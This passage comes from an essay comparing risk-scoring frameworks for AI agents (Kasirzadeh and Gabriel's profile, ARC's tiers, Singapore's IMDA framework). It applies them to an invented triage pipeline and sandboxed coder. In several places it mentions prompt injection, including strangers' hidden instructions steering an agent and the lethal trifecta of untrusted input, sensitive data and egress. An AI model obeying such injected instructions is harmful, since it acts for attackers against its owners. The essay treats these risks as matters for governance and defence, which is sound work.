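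Their profile of Claude with tools leaves this problem unsolved. They describe Claude as acting mainly in a mediated environment, with some capacity to affect the world more directly through computer operations, and they rate it E.3. That rating could mean intermediate impact in a mediated environment or constrained impact in a physical one. For a tool that moves money, it matters a great deal whether a person has to act before anything happens, and we can't tell from E.3.

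Adding a fourth row for live digital systems would be an easy fix. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and say that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale or reversibility could be added. Reversibility already has some influence, because they distinguish environments partly by whether people can reset them.

Scoring the triage pipeline and the sandboxed coder takes some guesswork.

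| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage pipeline | 1 or 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sandboxed coder | 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |

The pipeline gets 1 for autonomy if the rater focuses on its fixed steps and 5 if they focus on its lack of supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents at level 1 as predictable and tightly constrained, which favors the lower score. For efficacy, the pipeline gets 3 if we treat it like Claude, as a mostly mediated system that can make lasting changes. The coder also gets 3 if we count its complete control of a simulated environment, or 2 if we count the change it proposes, which affects the real world only through the programmer.

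If the pipeline gets 1 for autonomy, efficacy is the only dimension on which the coder might score lower than the pipeline. The profile doesn't record that strangers write the pipeline's input, but it can reflect a safer token. If the token only allowed the pipeline to add labels and comments, the pipeline's impact would be constrained and its efficacy would fall to 2.

### ARC's twelve scores and three tiers

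ARC is for organizations that build their own agents, and it uses answers to a long questionnaire to place each system in one of three tiers. Low-tier systems need measures such as documentation and audit logs, and medium-tier systems need measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. High-tier systems may need outside validation, regulatory reporting and board approval.

A rater scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. The last two columns below show the two invented systems' scores under ARC's criteria, and another rater could reasonably disagree with some of the scores.

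| Dimension | What scores 1 | What scores 3 | Triage pipeline | Sandboxed coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 3 | 3 |
| Decision scope | Decisions about one task | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions | 2 | 2 |
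| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public | 3 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 3 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive data | Regulated or highly valuable data | 1 | 2 |
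| Aggregation risk | Doesn't combine data | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 20 | 18 |

The rater also picks one of Feng and colleagues' five user roles, one for each level of autonomy. A system is in the top tier if it has any score of 3 or is at level 5, where the user only observes. Otherwise, any score of 2 puts it in the middle tier. Levels 3 and 4 can also move a borderline system from the low tier to the middle tier.

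ARC also averages the twelve scores and assigns at least the middle tier if the average reaches 1.5. But the average never changes the result, because any average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which has already decided the tier.

Both invented systems are in the top tier because both run unsupervised. The pipeline would stay there even if its owner replaced its token with one that could only add labels and comments, because it would still run unsupervised. The coder, however, would drop to the middle tier if the rater gave it a 2 for autonomy because of the programmer's final review, since it would then have no 3s.

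ARC measures oversight autonomy twice, as one of the twelve dimensions and as the user's role, but it barely counts control-flow autonomy. A separate checklist covers whether a system works in repeated cycles and adapts to feedback, which would help to tell an agent from a workflow, but the answers don't affect the tier. For coding assistants, ARC replaces this checklist with a list of 20 capabilities, which doesn't affect the tier either. ARC therefore doesn't assume that a fixed pipeline is safe.

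ARC's twelve dimensions do not include untrusted input, although its introduction describes several prompt injection attacks. They do include data sensitivity and data egress paths, which roughly cover the other two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Prompt injection is one of 20 extra risk factors for coding assistants, but the published rule sets the tier from the twelve scores and the user's role.

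ARC's examples show how much a system's tier depends on the rater. ARC gives a typical payment agent a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems, and a 1 for reversibility. The agent has no score above 2 and ends up in the middle tier. A system that only advises people gets a 3 for data sensitivity, because some of these systems use medical or financial records, and ends up in the top tier. If the rater had followed the rubric's wording on executing transactions, the payment agent would probably have been in the top tier too. ARC acknowledges that scoring is subjective.

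### Singapore's likelihood and impact factors

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is an official example. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026 as guidance for organizations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.0 treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and sorts its factors by those two components.

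| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the use case can tolerate | The agent's level of autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | The complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Access to external systems |
| Whether the agent can only read, or also make changes | |
| Whether people can easily reverse the changes | |

Access to external systems affects both impact and likelihood. An agent with this access might leak data to outside services or overwhelm them with requests, which adds to the impact. It might also read untrusted text from them, which makes a successful attack more likely.

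IMDA's table lists autonomy only as a factor in likelihood. Autonomy here means whether the agent can define the whole workflow or must follow a set procedure, which is close to control-flow autonomy. More freedom makes behavior less predictable and errors more likely, but how bad an error is depends on the factors in the table's other column. This fits the earlier comparison of an agent and a workflow with the same tools, although an agent could also make harm less likely by noticing a failed backup.

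The example of low autonomy in IMDA's table is an agent instructed to follow a standard procedure. A procedure written into a prompt constrains an agent less than one written in code, because the model can still depart from it, and a stranger's hidden instructions might cause it to. Anyone using the table should therefore check whether code enforces the procedure before rating a system as low in autonomy.

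The triage pipeline may fall outside the framework, which describes agentic systems as able to plan across multiple steps, but the factors still apply to it. The pipeline has low autonomy and a simple task, yet strangers write its input and its token can make changes that nobody can fully reverse. The sandboxed coder has high autonomy and a harder task, but it can't reach external systems and its changes disappear with the machine. IMDA's table doesn't score either system, so the owner would have to weigh these facts. It does show that the two systems need different precautions, mainly a token with fewer permissions for the pipeline and continued isolation for the coder.

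IMDA also recommends taint tracing, in which developers map how untrusted data moves through a system. The map would show the route from a stranger's bug report to the script that holds the token, and no score in ARC or in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile shows that route.

IMDA updated the framework in May 2026, keeping its four-part structure and drawing on feedback from more than 60 organizations, as Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes new case studies on matters such as multi-agent systems and people's tendency to trust automation too much. In October the government was reviewing its frameworks again to account for more autonomous systems, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A week later IMDA announced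 a testing guide for agentic systems and an accreditation scheme for testing firms, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports. Independent testers could check some of the answers organizations give about their own agents.

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by their intended use. If use alone set the category, the triage pipeline would be in the same one with either token, because its purpose is the same. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. It also argues that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is a poor assumption for agents that can adapt.

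### Which properties each framework counts

| Property | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | ARC | IMDA, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow autonomy | Mixed into autonomy | Barely | Yes, under likelihood |
| Oversight autonomy | Mixed into autonomy | Yes, twice | In its general account of autonomy, but not in the factor table |
| Tool permissions | Partly, through efficacy | Yes, mainly as action authority and system reach | Yes, as scope of actions and external access |
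| Reversibility | Partly, through the type of environment | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted input | No | No | Yes, through external access |
| Sensitive data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity of the goal or task | Yes | No | Yes |
| Range of tasks | Yes | No | No |
| How the properties combine | Four separate ratings | The highest score sets the tier | Two groups of factors, with no scores |

Only IMDA's table covers permissions, reversibility and untrusted input. ARC omits untrusted input even though it has more dimensions than IMDA's table has factors. ARC mostly covers what an agent can do and which data it holds, with much less on who else might control it.

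### What each way of combining scores loses

A profile keeps the most information but often doesn't show which of two systems ranks higher. Without weighing the dimensions against each other, we can say one system is higher overall only if it is at least as high on all of them. If scores on different dimensions were independent and never tied, one of two systems would be higher on all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions only one time in eight, and on all twelve of ARC's about once in 2,000. Real scores are often tied or related, so clear cases will be more common, but a developer with 50 profiles would still have to make many judgments about which differences matter.

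An average can rank any set of systems, but it can also hide a dangerous property among harmless ones. A system that scores 3 for reversibility and 1 for everything else averages 1.17 on ARC's scale, the same as ARC's example of a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. ARC's physical agents, which include surgical robots and self-driving cars, average 1.92, below the 2.08 of a typical agent that uses outside software services. Averages also depend on how the designers divide up the dimensions. Splitting reversibility into three questions would count it three times without adding any new information.

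The maximum rule prevents this dilution. ARC justifies it on the principle that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". This makes sense for a system that could make a large irreversible payment, but the rule treats every 3 as equally serious. A writing assistant that remembers its user's preferred spelling for months would get a 3 for persistence and be placed in the top tier with the surgical robots, even if it could only suggest words.

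The rule also doesn't lower an agent's tier when one danger is removed but another remains, as in the example of the pipeline's token. It can also place a large share of agents in the top tier. ARC puts four of its seven typical agents there, three in the middle tier and none in the bottom. Even the code-suggestion tool is in the middle tier, although a separate table in the same framework gives the lowest tier as the expected one for such tools.

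Neither an average nor a maximum score captures combinations of properties well. Access to confidential data and several controlled ways of sending it out each score 2, so a system with both could be in the middle tier even if strangers could also write its input. Together, these three properties form the lethal trifecta. Meta's Rule of Two handles this better because it is based on the combination of properties.

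A third rule could score IMDA's factors from 1 to 3 and multiply the highest impact score by the highest likelihood score. IMDA doesn't propose this, but it follows from treating risk as probability times severity. The table compares this rule with the other two, using the ARC scores above for the first two rows. With the safer token, the pipeline's reversibility score falls to 1 and, we assume, its blast radius score falls to 2.

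| Rule | Pipeline | Pipeline with the safer token | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (ARC's tier) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of ARC's twelve scores | 1.67 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Highest impact × highest likelihood | 9 | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, the pipeline gets 3 for likelihood because strangers write its input, and the coder gets 3 because of its autonomy. The safer token lowers the pipeline's impact from 3 to 2, and the coder's impact is 2 because the project's code may be confidential.

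The average and the product both improve when the owner replaces the token. But the gap between the pipeline and the coder on the average is only two points out of a possible 24, and one changed judgment could erase it. The product's weakness is that a score of 3 doesn't mean three times the danger of a 1. In an earlier invented example, the pipeline's average loss was 60 times the coder's, but products of two three-point scores can differ by a factor of nine at most.

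### The case for a single number

An organization may still be right to want one number, because even a crude form is better than leaving most systems unexamined. Suppose a bank has 200 systems and a reviewer needs half an hour to complete ARC's form for each, or 100 hours in total. If a detailed study of how each system could fail took a week, one person would need about four years to study them all, and many of the systems would have changed by then.

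A simple rule is also easier to audit. If a system is in the top tier because of a 3 for reversibility, an auditor can ask to see the tool that makes irreversible changes. If it is in the lowest tier, the auditor can check a few of the 1s against its credentials and logs. When a profile has no fixed rule, a manager who wants a quick launch has more room to argue that the worrying dimension matters least. Even with a rule, the manager could press the rater for lower scores, but each score would be on record.

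ARC's defenders can also answer the complaint that it is too strict, because a top-tier rating requires more checks but doesn't forbid the system. ARC cites ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service as a useful innovation that was introduced despite its high-risk features. It also argues that finding dangerous properties early lets developers add safeguards before the product is finished. This is plausible, though if most systems need the strictest checks, a small team may do them badly.

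The bank can keep using the twelve scores after it has the tier. If 100 of its 200 systems landed in the top tier, the reviewer could start with those that score 3 for both action authority and reversibility, and leave the assistant that remembers spelling until later. The reviewer would also need to add a question about who can write each system's input. Without it, a payment tool that reads only instructions from the bank's accountants could get the same scores as one that reads invoices from anyone with an email address.
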